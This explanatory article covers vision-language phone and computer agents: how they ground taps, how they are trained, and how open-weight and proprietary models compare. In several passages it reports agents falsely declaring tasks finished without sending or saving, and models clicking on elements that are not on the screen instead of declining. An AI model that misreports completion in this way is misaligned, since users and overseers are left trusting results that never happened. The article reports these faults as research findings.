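# Vision-language models as phone and computer agents: what they can do, and how open-weight models compare with proprietary ones

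## What is a GUI agent, and what counts as an open-weight one?

A GUI agent is software that operates a phone or computer through its graphical user interface (GUI), the same buttons, menus and text fields that people use. It is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text, including descriptions of actions. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent taps, types and swipes until it declares the task finished or reaches its step limit.

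The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) describes an agent built by the Chinese phone maker vivo. In one example, someone about to board a plane wants the English offline pack in a translation app. The model receives the request and a screenshot of the app's home page, and it answers with one action, a tap on Settings. The software around the model carries out the tap and takes a new screenshot, which shows an entry for offline translation packs. The model chooses that entry, and on the next screen it chooses the download button on the card for English. Another screenshot shows whether the download went through. The model card for inclusionAI's *UI-Venus-2-9B* describes the same cycle of observing, reasoning, acting and observing again for websites and desktop programs.

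The wording of a request gives little idea of how many turns it will take. vivo's researchers point out that "Book me a ticket" can need more than ten steps. The MAI-UI Team's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a longer example. A user who is meeting a friend for coffee asks the agent to look up the address in a map app, find the most popular café within a kilometre in a review app, and then summarise what people recommend there, using the first three posts in a social media app. The agent has to carry the name of the café from one app to the next, and a mistake in the first app spoils the work in the others.

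Programs usually exchange information through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. Most phone apps don't offer outsiders an API for ordinary tasks, but they all have a screen. An agent that can read and operate screens can therefore, in principle, use any app without the cooperation of the company behind it. This generality is the main attraction of GUI agents, and the MAI-UI Team gives it as the reason for building them.

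Phones make an agent's job harder. The agent has to long-press and drag as well as tap, and everyday tasks involve many separate apps. In China they also use mini-apps, small programs that open inside a larger app such as WeChat. Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Open Models for Agentic Phone Use*, stress that the outcome of a phone task depends on things a single screenshot may not show, such as whether the user has logged in, what permissions the app has and how the company's servers respond. Pop-ups, expired logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated visitors) interrupt the work, and some actions, such as payments, are hard to reverse. Phone agents therefore commonly have a way to pause for the user. For example, the system description of Phone Agent carried by the hosting company FriendliAI includes a confirmation step for sensitive actions and a human takeover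 at logins and verification codes.

### The basic terms

The software around the model is called the harness. It feeds the model screenshots, carries out the model's actions, and sets which actions are available and how many steps are allowed. It may also add memory, planning or other models. Tang and colleagues regard the harness as part of the agent's capability, so a test score reflects both the model and the harness. Two teams can get different results from the same model just because their harnesses differ.

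The models are either general-purpose or GUI-specialised. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, can operate interfaces as well as do other work, such as writing code and reading charts. A GUI-specialised model has had further training mainly to operate interfaces. The distinction is becoming less clear because the makers of general-purpose models now train them for this work too. For example, Alibaba's Qwen group reports phone, browser and desktop results for its general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B alongside results in mathematics and document reading.

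Many specialised models are also built from general-purpose ones. vivo started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tang and colleagues built PhoneBuddy on Qwen3.5-4B, and inclusionAI, which publishes models from the Chinese company Ant Group, built UI-Venus-2-9B on Qwen3.5-9B. The names end with the model's size, so "4B" means four billion parameters, the numbers set during training. "35B-A3B" means 35 billion parameters, of which about three billion are active at any one time, and a model with fewer active parameters needs less computation to run.

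Researchers test phone agents on emulators and on real phones. An emulator is software that imitates a phone and can be reset to the same state before each attempt, so that every agent faces the same task. AndroidWorld, the most widely used phone benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems), runs on an emulator. Real-device tests use physical phones with commercial apps, live accounts and live networks, where an app's content may change from day to day. In both settings the usual measure is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes in full, on the first attempt unless stated otherwise. An agent that completes nine steps of a booking and then picks the wrong date scores the same as one that never found the app. vivo's researchers defend this strict scoring by arguing that a mostly completed task is worth nothing to the phone's owner, which seems right for a booking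 and perhaps less so for a search.

### From recordings to trained agents

Current work on GUI agents took shape around 2023, when Android in the Wild provided a large dataset of recordings of people carrying out instructions on Android devices. A model could learn from these recordings to predict the next action. Predicting a plausible next action is easier than finishing a task, however, because a recording doesn't show how the device would respond if the model did something the demonstrator did not.

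AppAgent, also from 2023, instead used written prompts to have an existing general-purpose VLM operate a phone, without changing the model. Other early systems divided the work among several modules, typically one to plan, one to act and one to record what had happened. According to vivo's researchers, errors and lost information passed from module to module and grew with the length of the task, and the repeated model calls made these agents slow.

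From 2025, the leading developers began training a single model end to end, so that it learned to read the screen, find the right spot on it, plan and act together. ByteDance's UI-TARS was an early and influential example. Tang and colleagues place UI-Venus, Step-GUI, GUI-Owl and MAI-UI in the same group. The most recent change is training on physical phones. By mid-2026, Alibaba was using more than 100 of them for part of Qwen-UI-Agent's training, and vivo reports using hundreds.

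### Four degrees of access

How far outsiders can use, check or improve one of these agents depends on what its maker has released. The word "open" covers several situations, four of which are worth distinguishing.

An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes its weights, or trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, test it and train it further. Its training data and code need not be public. Hardware limits who can run the largest models. The files for mPLUG's *GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct*, a GUI-specialised model, come to 66.7 gigabytes on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their models. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is also open-weight, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files come to 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Only an organisation with a data centre is likely to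 run it. Licences also vary. GUI-Owl carries the permissive MIT licence, while the licence for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, obliged large commercial products to display the model's name.

Publishing the training data along with the weights lets others see what the model learned from and repeat the training. This is a much larger commitment than releasing the weights alone, and a project can call itself open without making it. The project page for PhoneBuddy, PhoneBuddyAI's *Open Phone-Use Agents*, links to a model and code but lists no dataset, although the first stage of training used 950,758 recorded action steps. A project can also release its code, with or without the weights and data. Neurohive's *ClawGUI* article reports that researchers at Zhejiang University released the code of ClawGUI, a framework for building and testing GUI agents, together with the weights of a 2B model.

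The maker of a *service-only* model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers. Customers send it screenshots and receive actions. Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro are all service-only. Outsiders can run any benchmark on such a model, but they cannot train it further, and they can repeat a test only while the maker keeps the same version available.

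Some GUI agents are described in a report but never released, so outsiders have the maker's account but can't run the model. Qwen-UI-Agent is the most prominent case. In early August 2026, days after the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* was published, its Hugging Face page linked to no model, and eesel AI's *Qwen-UI-Agent review* called the agent the best phone agent "you cannot run yet". vivo's comparison table includes five unreleased models. All five have a blank in the column for vivo's own real-phone benchmark, presumably because vivo couldn't test them, and the table includes their AndroidWorld scores only because their makers published them.

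Models available only as a service and models described only in a report are both proprietary, because their makers have not released the weights. The difference between them greatly affects how much to trust a score.

### How sources label the same model

The technical literature uses these categories inconsistently, sometimes even within a single document. The Qwen-UI-Agent report compares its agent with Qwen 3.7 Plus in two tables that each have a column headed "Access / Size". One table lists Qwen 3.7 Plus by its parameter count, 397B-A17B, as it does models with public weights, while the other lists it as "Closed-source". A reader who saw only the first table could think the model was downloadable, especially since Qwen released a model of the same size, from the older Qwen3.5 series, in February 2026. vivo's table lists Qwen 3.7 Plus among the closed models and includes its size.

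vivo's own labels raise a different problem. Under the heading "Open Source" the table includes Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-Flash and GLM5.3-Flash, and for each of them it gives the means of access as "API". There is nothing contradictory in this as such, since a tester may find it convenient to use the maker's service even when the weights are public. With Qwen3.8-Max, though, the service and the download are different products. Alibaba launched the model as a service on 3 August 2026 and promised the weights for the following week, according to Quartz (2026). The weights did appear, under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and the model card from Qwen describes them as "text-only". Image input comes with the hosted Qwen3.8-Max. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets a model that cannot read a screenshot, and the version that can is available only from Alibaba.

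Qwen3.8-Max can reasonably be called open for most purposes, and DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) gives its rank "among open models" on a general index of ability. But for a GUI agent that works from screenshots, it is available only as a service. Whether it counts as open affects the rankings. The abstract of vivo's report presents BlueLM-GUI's 84.9% on AndroidWorld as the best result among open-source models, but a table in the report lists Qwen3.8-Max at 85.3% under the open-source heading. The claim can be true only if BlueLM-GUI counts as open and Qwen3.8-Max does not.

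### Which of the main models anyone can download

The table gives the release status of the models that matter most for comparing open-weight and proprietary agents. It classifies each model by what a person could download and use to operate a phone from screenshots.

| Model | Weights to download | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes, since July 2026 | Open-weight | Willison |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes, with image input | Open-weight | Qwen |
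| PhoneBuddy | Yes | Open-weight | PhoneBuddyAI |
| UI-Venus-2.0, 9B | Yes | Open-weight | inclusionAI |
| UI-Venus-2.0, 27B | No | Unreleased | *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Text-only version | Service only | Qwen |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | None as of early August 2026 | Unreleased | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| BlueLM-GUI | Unconfirmed | Provisionally unreleased | None |

The PhoneBuddy models differ in training as well as size. The PhoneBuddyAI account on Hugging Face has a 0.8B version and a 4B version trained with real apps. The hosting company Featherless offers the main 4B version as *PhoneBuddy-4B*. This version was also trained on imitation apps and has the best published scores. inclusionAI reports results for 9B and 27B versions of UI-Venus-2.0. The 27B scores higher on every phone benchmark reported, but only the 9B can be downloaded.

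Of these models, BlueLM-GUI has the least certain open-weight status. vivo's report gives a GitHub address and compares the model with open-source ones, but a public release of the weights remains unconfirmed. BlueLM-GUI and Qwen-UI-Agent have the most striking results by small models on real phones, and each came first on a real-phone benchmark that its own maker designed. Until the weights are public, those results are much better evidence of what Alibaba and vivo can build than of what anyone else can download and run.

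## How does a model turn a screenshot into the next tap?

A phone agent works in a loop, whether its model is open-weight or proprietary. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far. It writes some reasoning and then an action in a fixed format, such as a tap with two coordinates. The harness extracts the action from the text and carries it out, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the task ends. Because the model acts on the phone only through the harness, an action in the wrong format has no effect.

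Researchers usually describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, on the Alibaba agent that preceded Qwen-UI-Agent, define it by four parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states. A state covers everything that affects what happens next, including data that the screen doesn't show.
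- *O* is the set of observations, each made up of the instruction and one or more screenshots.
- *A* is the set of actions, such as tapping, swiping and typing.
- *T* is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and gives the next state.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileWorld*, a phone benchmark, add a reward that is 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. The model supplies the policy, π, which is the rule for choosing an action:

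*a*ₜ = π(*I*, *o*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

Here *t* is the step number, *I* is the instruction, *o*ₜ is the current observation, *h*ₜ is the history of earlier observations and actions, and *a*ₜ is the action the model outputs. In the translation app example from vivo, *I* is the request for the English offline pack. At the second step, *o*₂ is the settings screen, *h*₂ contains the home screen and the tap on Settings, and *a*₂ is a tap on the entry for offline packs.

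"Partially observable" means that the screenshot shows only part of the state. It may not show that a login has expired, for example. The function *T* gives exactly one next state, which is true of a real phone only if the state includes the app company's servers and the next advertisement they will send. The agent can't see these, so the same tap on the same screen can lead to different screens on different days.

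The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* uses a slightly fuller version, (*r*ₜ, **a**ₜ) = π_θ(*I*, *o*ₜ, *h*ₜ). The model produces reasoning, *r*ₜ, as well as an action, and the bold **a**ₜ may stand for several actions in a row. Training changes only θ, the model's parameters, while the harness and the phone determine the inputs *I*, *o*ₜ and *h*ₜ.

### From pixels to tokens

A VLM converts an image into tokens, the same kind of unit in which it processes text. *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in Qwen3-VL, the model family from which Zhou and colleagues built MAI-UI. The image encoder cuts the screenshot into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then merges each block of four patches into one token covering 32 by 32 pixels. A phone screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels becomes about 2,500 tokens, as much input as several pages of text.

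How accurately a model hits a target depends heavily on the target's size in tokens. Wang and colleagues define the token span as σ = *sk*/32, where *s* is the target's shorter side in pixels and *k* is the factor by which the harness has enlarged the image. They found that accuracy rises steeply until the span reaches about three tokens and improves much less beyond that. At normal size, three tokens correspond to 96 pixels, so a phone button 120 pixels high exceeds that span, while a 48-pixel icon covers only one and a half tokens. Designers size the main buttons on a phone for fingers, so a model can hit them more easily than the small toolbar icons in desktop software.

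Sending a larger image is an obvious remedy, but it takes more computation. Doubling the width and height of the phone screenshot raises the count to about 10,000 tokens, which the agent must process at every step. Developers therefore often limit image size, but a good model can score poorly if the harness sends images at sizes it wasn't trained on. In *POINTS-GUI-G*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) at first trained their model on images no larger than 2000 by 2000 pixels but tested it without a limit, and it did poorly on the larger screenshots. Raising the training limit and adding one in testing together improved its score by more than 10 percentage points on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on high-resolution screens.

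### How the model writes a position

The model writes the position of a tap as coordinates in text. Some datasets give these coordinates in raw pixels and others as fractions of the screen. Zhao and colleagues found both in the public training data and converted everything to a scale from 0 to 1 with three decimal places. A grid from 0 to 1000 gives the same precision in whole numbers.

Suppose that a model using this grid outputs (512, 310) for a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels. The harness converts each number separately:

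*x* = 512 ÷ 1000 × 1080 ≈ 553

*y* = 310 ÷ 1000 × 2400 = 744

The tap lands on pixel (553, 744). One step on the grid is about 1 pixel across and 2.4 pixels down, so rounding won't make the tap miss anything the size of a button. But if the harness treated (512, 310) as raw pixels instead of grid coordinates, it would tap 434 pixels too high, probably on some other element.

### Ways of locating the target

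Grounding means finding the exact place on the screen that an instruction refers to. Most current GUI-specialised models do it by writing coordinates directly, as in the example above. This needs only a screenshot and works on any app, but the model has to turn what it recognises in an image into precise numbers. General-purpose models used to be very bad at this. In a comparison in *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's older GPT-4o hit 0.8% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro.

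Numbered marks let the model choose an element without giving its coordinates. A detection program finds the buttons and icons, the harness draws a numbered box around each, and the model answers with a number. OmniParser V2, one such detection program, raised GPT-4o's score to 39.5%. But the model can't choose an element that the detector missed. Fu and colleagues show a case in which the requested toolbar control had no mark.

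The accessibility tree is the operating system's structured list of on-screen elements, made for screen readers. A harness can pass this list to the model as text, let it name an element, and tap the centre of that element. Where the list is complete, the positions are exact. But the list depends on how carefully each app's developers have labelled their buttons, and it may contain little about a game, a map or anything else that an app draws as a picture. Zhou and colleagues use accessibility trees mainly to locate elements when they prepare training data. Zhao and colleagues warn that positions taken from such lists contain errors and need filtering even for that purpose.

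A harness can also divide the work between two models. A planner chooses the next action and describes its target in words, for example "the download button on the English card", and a separate grounding model returns the coordinates. This lets a strong general-purpose model operate a screen even if it is poor at locating targets itself. *ScreenSeekeR*, which combined GPT-4o as planner with the 7B grounding model OS-Atlas, reached 48.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, according to the results collected in *MHVF* (2026). This approach requires at least one extra model call per step, and a vague description can lead the grounding model to select the wrong one of two similar buttons.

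As general-purpose models have learned to write accurate coordinates, there is less reason to use the extra components. The remaining difficulty is mostly with small targets, and the usual remedy is to have the model look at the screen a second time before acting.

### Zooming in, and current results

Zhou and colleagues describe a simple form of zooming. The model first gives a rough position on the whole screenshot. The harness then cuts out a window around that position, half as wide and half as high as the screen, enlarges it to the original size and sends it to the model with the same instruction. In the example above, the window around (553, 744) measures 540 by 1200 pixels and has its top left corner at (283, 144). If the model now answers (500, 520) on the 0–1000 grid, the harness converts this to a position within the window and adds the corner:

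*x* = 283 + 0.500 × 540 = 553

*y* = 144 + 0.520 × 1200 = 768

The corrected tap is 24 pixels lower. The 48-pixel icon spans three tokens in the second image, which takes no more compute to process than the first. This method raised the score of the 32B version of MAI-UI on ScreenSpot-Pro from 67.9% to 73.5%.

That benchmark contains 1,581 requests to locate something in screenshots of professional desktop software, such as programs for engineering and video editing. A click counts as correct if it falls inside the target's outline. The table compares scores from a single view of the screen with scores after zooming or cropping. The results for the newest models come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

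| Model | Access | Single view (%) | With zooming or cropping (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | 92.7 | Not given | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proprietary | 87.3 | Not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | 76.9 | Not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 74.8 | 87.9 | Fu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 57.4 | 82.3 | Fu and colleagues |
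| Seed 2.1 Pro | Proprietary | 65.3 | 80.7 | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | Unreleased | 76.6 | 81.5 | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Open-weight | 72.9 | 80.3 | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| Gemma-4-31B | Open-weight | 7.5 | 69.5 | Fu and colleagues |

The right-hand scores come from different procedures, so small differences between them mean little. Fu and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure than Zhou and colleagues. Their harness detects text and components and adds a list of them. The model chooses which region to enlarge and by how much, and a further call checks each proposed crop or click. If a proposal is rejected, the process returns to the full screen.

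With zooming, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 shrinks from 17 points to under 6, and Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google that almost never hits the target without it, scores above two thirds. Much of the single-view difference between general-purpose models therefore comes from how accurately they aim rather than whether they recognise the right control. The newest proprietary models hardly need zooming, and GPT-6 Astra scores higher from one view than any of the zoomed results in the table.

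Further training can teach a model to zoom in. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that training the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B to crop and inspect the image raised its score by 11.89 points to 81.15%, level with Qwen-UI-Agent. Zooming in helps most with small icons. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), a method that adapts the view to the request raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in computer-aided design software from 14.1% to 40.6%.

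Zooming can also cause errors, because a close-up can cut off the panel or heading that tells two similar buttons apart. In *GroundCascade*, Phoulady and Phoulady (2026) gave Indeed-UI-32B, a model specialised in grounding, a second, zoomed view of the screen. This corrected 184 wrong answers and spoiled 42 right ones, raising accuracy from 73.69% to 82.67%. Their full system accepts the zoomed answer if it lies within 1% of the screen's width and height from the first. Otherwise it consults a second model, which is smaller and weaker but helps because it makes different mistakes. If the answers still conflict, it makes one last attempt on a crop that includes all the candidates. The system scored 85.33%, the top result on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average of 2.56 model calls per request.

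Wang and colleagues use the same fact with a single model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 63.5% of the time with a fixed crop and 59.6% with a crop fitted to the target, but at least one of the two answers was right 68.9% of the time. Their system draws a circle at each candidate position, has the model judge whether the circle is on the requested element, and keeps the candidate with the better score.

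They also tested requests for elements that weren't on the screen, using 54 examples from another benchmark, OSWorld-G. From a single view, Qwen3-VL always produced a place to click instead of declining. Even with the added checks, the 8B model declined only 27.8% of the requests and the 32B model 14.8%. For a phone agent, this may be a more worrying fault than a near miss, because an agent that has opened the wrong page will often be looking for a button that isn't there.

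Models find the right element much more easily on most phone screens than in engineering software. On ScreenSpot-V2, which uses everyday interfaces, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives 97.5% for its own 27B model, 96.6% for Seed 2.1 Pro and 95.3% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B. UI-Venus-1.5-2B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scores 92.8%. Missed taps are therefore unlikely to be the main reason open-weight models do worse on difficult phone tasks. High scores also don't guarantee that an agent will complete its tasks, because the benchmarks name the element to find, whereas an agent has to work out which element it needs. In long tasks, click mistakes are still an important cause of failure, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which divided more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to see where agents went wrong.

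### What an agent can do besides tap

The action space is the list of actions that the harness accepts. The lists used by Zhou and colleagues, Kong and colleagues and the Qwen-UI-Agent team differ in detail but overlap heavily. A typical one for a phone looks like this:

| Action | What the model supplies | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tap, double tap, long press | One position | Pressing buttons, opening hidden menus |
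| Swipe or drag | A direction, or a start and an end | Scrolling, moving sliders |
| Type | Text | Filling the field that is currently selected |
| Open app | The app's name | Skipping the search for an icon |
| System button | Back, home, menu or enter | Leaving a page, submitting text |
| Wait | Sometimes a duration | Letting a page load |
| Answer | Text | Replying to a question such as "What's on today?" |
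| Ask the user | A question or request | Getting missing details or consent |
| Finish | Success or failure | Ending the task |

Some harnesses also accept typed commands or calls to outside services in place of taps.

Even simple actions depend on one another. A "type" action enters text into whichever field is selected, so if the preceding tap misses the search box by a few pixels, the text can end up in the wrong place or not be entered at all.

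An agent should ask the user for information that is missing from the instruction and unavailable on the phone, rather than invent it. Kong and colleagues give the example of a request to email Kevin when neither the email app nor the contacts app has his address. Such uncommon actions are harder for models to choose. Frequent actions such as tapping, dragging and typing made up 80.1% of the actions in Qwen-UI-Agent's training data. Before the team gave the model extra training on the rarer actions, it received 71.5% of the available reward on them, compared with 88.3% on the frequent ones.

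The model also has to judge when the task is done and choose the "finish" action itself. The Qwen-UI-Agent paper lists premature completion among the agent's recurring errors: the agent writes a message or edits a document, then declares success without sending or saving it.

### History, memory and several actions at once

The formula for the policy includes the whole history, but sending all of it as images would take too many tokens for most harnesses. At 2,500 tokens per screenshot, a 28-step task would end with about 70,000 tokens of screenshots, most of them out of date. In training, Qwen-UI-Agent receives screenshots from a five-step window, which take about 12,500 tokens at the same rate. For earlier steps, it keeps only the text of its reasoning and actions.

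This saves a lot of computation, but the model loses anything in the dropped screenshots that it didn't write down. In the café task, the screenshot with the café's name may have left the window by the time the agent needs the name in the next app. The agent still has the name only if it appeared in the model's reasoning or in something the agent typed. Kong and colleagues list long-term memory and checking the state of the task among the open problems for phone agents.

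A harness can help by keeping notes outside the model's input. OpenAI describes an experimental version of this for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its programming tool. The model takes notes when its input space fills up and can search the earlier material for details the notes left out. The announcement is about programming, but phone agents face the same problem, because a summary written at step 10 may omit a fact needed at step 25.

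Agents can also save time by issuing several actions in one turn. If a form has three visible empty fields, the model doesn't need a new screenshot after filling each one. On two sets of desktop tasks, Qwen-UI-Agent issued about 40% of its actions in such batches, with an average of 3.1 actions per batch. In one case it sent 21 actions in a row to fill in an email and open the attachment window, then checked the screen because its next action depended on the window's contents.

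However, the agent doesn't check the screen between actions in a batch. If a pop-up appears after the first tap, the second and third taps may land on it. Batching therefore suits predictable sequences and is riskier on a live phone, where interruptions are common.

### How small errors add up

A phone task is a chain of steps, and a high success rate at each step doesn't guarantee a high success rate overall. Suppose that an agent performs each step correctly with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. Kong and colleagues found that, with an agent based on GPT-5, tasks took 14.3 steps on average in AndroidWorld and 27.8 in MobileWorld. At 98% reliability per step:

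0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75

0.98²⁸ ≈ 0.57

The same agent would complete about 75% of the shorter tasks and 57% of the longer ones. Raising its reliability to 99% per step would increase success on 28-step tasks to about 75%, and reaching 90% on them would take 99.6% per step. Small differences in per-step reliability are therefore one reason why two agents with similar scores on short tasks can have very different scores on long ones. Zhou and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for shortcuts that replace a long run of taps with a few direct calls to a service.

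The calculation is only a rough guide, however, because agents can notice and undo mistakes. After a wrong tap, the next screenshot usually shows an unexpected page, and the agent can press the back button. If it catches and reverses half of its errors, 98% reliability has about the same effect as 99%. Qwen-UI-Agent showed more of this behaviour after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on whole tasks and receives a reward for each success. On desktop tasks, the share of attempts that included at least one check of the result rose by 14.7%, and the share of declared successes that were really failures fell by 11.2%. Recovery takes extra steps, so it also depends on the harness's step limit. When the limit was raised from 50 steps to 100, the 27B model's success rate on MobileWorld increased from 82.1% to 85.5%.

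Errors aren't independent. If a tap has no effect, the model receives nearly the same screenshot again and is likely to make the same choice. In one test, an early version of Qwen-UI-Agent had to create an invitation link on the social network Mastodon. It repeatedly pressed the share icon on the wrong page until it ran out of steps. A later version recognised that it was on the wrong page and found the link through Mastodon's web interface.

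Repeated mistakes of this kind lower the average reliability per step without ruining many tasks. A hundred tasks of 14 steps contain 1,400 steps, and at 98% reliability 28 of them go wrong. Those errors would spoil about 25 tasks if they were scattered at random, but only seven if they came four to a task. An agent that always fails at date pickers but is otherwise dependable may therefore complete more tasks than the formula predicts, while failing every task that involves a date picker.

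An agent can recover from a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can undo it. It can easily see that it has opened the wrong page and go back. But a wrong date in a booking form may look normal in every later screenshot, so the agent has no reason to correct it. Other mistakes can't be undone even if the agent notices them. It can press the back button after tapping the wrong contact, for example, but that won't unsend a message.

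## How are models trained to operate phones?

Developers usually train a general-purpose VLM to operate phones in three stages. In continued pre-training, the model learns from a very large collection of recorded screens and actions, most of which nobody has checked closely. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it imitates a smaller set of recordings that the developer has verified. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks itself and receives a reward based on the results.

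vivo put BlueLM-GUI through all three stages, and the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* includes experiments that remove or change one of them at a time. The starting model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored about 95% on two tests of screen understanding. Yet it completed only 36.6% of the tasks in vivo's basic phone benchmark, even though its prompt contained examples of how to call each action.

| Training | Tasks completed (%) |
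|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.6 |
| SFT only | 64.1 |
| Continued pre-training, then SFT | 70.8 |
| Stronger SFT model, used for the RL tests | 74.9 |
| The same model after RL on old recordings | 73.9 |
| The same model after RL on live attempts | 82.0 |

The last three rows start from a better fine-tuned model than the rows above them, so they should be compared only with one another.

### Continued pre-training

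This stage uses the same objective as ordinary language-model training. From the same input that it gets in use, here called *x*, the model learns to predict the recorded response *y*, one token at a time, by minimising

*L* = −Σⱼ log π(*y*ⱼ | *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁, *x*)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the reasoning and action in the recording. vivo used about 15 billion tokens for this training, roughly 70% from GUI trajectories (full sequences of screens and actions). The rest covered screen understanding, general questions and the use of software tools, mainly to stop the model from losing abilities it already had. vivo left the image encoder unchanged and trained only the language part of the model.

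Most of these recordings went into the training data after automatic cleaning, without anyone checking whether the task had succeeded. An agent that taps correctly through five screens and then fails on the sixth still produces five usable examples. The failed step is also included, but vivo accepts some noise of this kind because verified recordings accumulate slowly.

The model mostly gets better at keeping track of a task, such as which part it has reached and whether the last action worked. Its score on ScreenSpot-V2 fell slightly, from 93.1% to 91.9%, while its success rate on whole tasks rose by 6.7 points. vivo then cut screen-understanding data, shrinking the pre-training collection by about 40%, and raised the share of trajectories. The success rate then rose slightly further, from 70.8% to 71.9%. More training on recognising buttons seems to help little when a model already recognises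 nearly all of them.

vivo concludes that continued pre-training is necessary, which goes further than the experiment does. The model that had this stage also saw 15 billion more tokens, and the comparison doesn't include one that received the same recordings during fine-tuning. PhoneBuddy, which Tencent published in June 2026, went straight from the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B to fine-tuning on nearly a million action steps and still became a strong agent. The recordings probably matter more than whether they have a stage to themselves.

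### Supervised fine-tuning

The objective stays the same in fine-tuning, but the recordings are better. vivo used about 5 billion tokens at this stage, and much of the work went into deciding which attempts had succeeded. Three automatic evaluators examine each recording. One checks data from the phone itself, such as files and logs, to see whether the offline pack really downloaded. Another breaks the task into milestones and looks for each one. The third checks the whole sequence of actions for unnecessary steps and false claims of completion. When the phone's data is conclusive, it normally determines the verdict. When it isn't and the other two evaluators disagree, a person decides. A recording that contains an unsafe action, such as an unauthorised payment, counts as a failure even if the task was completed.

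vivo also turns failures into training material. If a single step went wrong, a stronger model rewrites that step. If the early steps were right but the agent couldn't finish, vivo can change the instruction instead. In one example, the agent had to compare the price of a pair of headphones in two shopping apps and order the cheaper one. It made the comparison but couldn't check out, because the account had no payment method. Cutting the checkout and rewriting the request as a price comparison gives a correct, shorter example. Mistakes that keep recurring lead to new tasks aimed at the same weakness.

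The first kind of repair is limited because the phone is already in a different state by the time the stronger model corrects a step, so nobody can try the new action and see the result. The model being trained learns a sensible next action from a bad position, but doesn't see the rest of the recovery.

Models trained by imitation are generally weak at recovering from mistakes, because successful recordings mostly show correct actions on the expected screens. *OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to add more examples of recovery to the training data. A weaker model starts the task while Gemini 3.1 Pro monitors it. When Gemini detects that the weaker model is going off course, it takes over for at least three steps and then hands back control. Only Gemini's steps become training targets, but the earlier mistakes remain in the history, so the trained model learns what to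 do after an error.

Training on recordings with interventions worked better than two simpler methods, in tests that used 1,500 recordings per method to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Recordings with interventions gave 48.3% on AndroidWorld, while recordings made by Gemini alone gave 44.8%. Human reviewers counted an average of 1.56 recoveries per recording with interventions and 0.42 per recording by Gemini alone. When the weaker model instead learned from its own successful attempts over three rounds, it reached only 33.8%. The 3.5-point gain from adding interventions is modest but larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 1.5 points either way.

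Fine-tuning also teaches BlueLM-GUI when to ask the user a question or hand over the phone. The model learns the format of both actions in pre-training, and the verified recordings used in fine-tuning provide examples of when to use them.

### Reinforcement learning on live attempts

No set of recordings can cover every pop-up and slow page on a phone. With reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries to handle them itself and learns from the results. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), an earlier system called DigiRL showed that models could control devices much better after learning from live attempts than after fine-tuning alone.

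vivo's experiment suggests that the live part is essential. RL on attempts collected in advance lowered the success rate by a point, from 74.9% to 73.9%, while RL on live attempts raised it to 82.0%. Old recordings can only make the model more or less likely to repeat the recorded actions, because they don't show where a different one would have led.

The experiment can't show how much of the 7.1-point gain over fine-tuning depended on using real phones, because it compares live attempts with replayed ones, not physical phones with emulators. The report nevertheless presents the result as evidence for training on real phones. It also describes the whole training loop as running on them, but its description of the set-up lists Android emulators alongside the hundreds of phones.

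In each round, BlueLM-GUI makes eight attempts at each of eight tasks, with at most 20 steps per attempt. The phones have current apps and signed-in accounts, so a safety system blocks actions that involve money, private data or prohibited content. A judge model scores each attempt. vivo then uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares attempts at the same task with one another. In its basic form, the advantage of attempt *i* is

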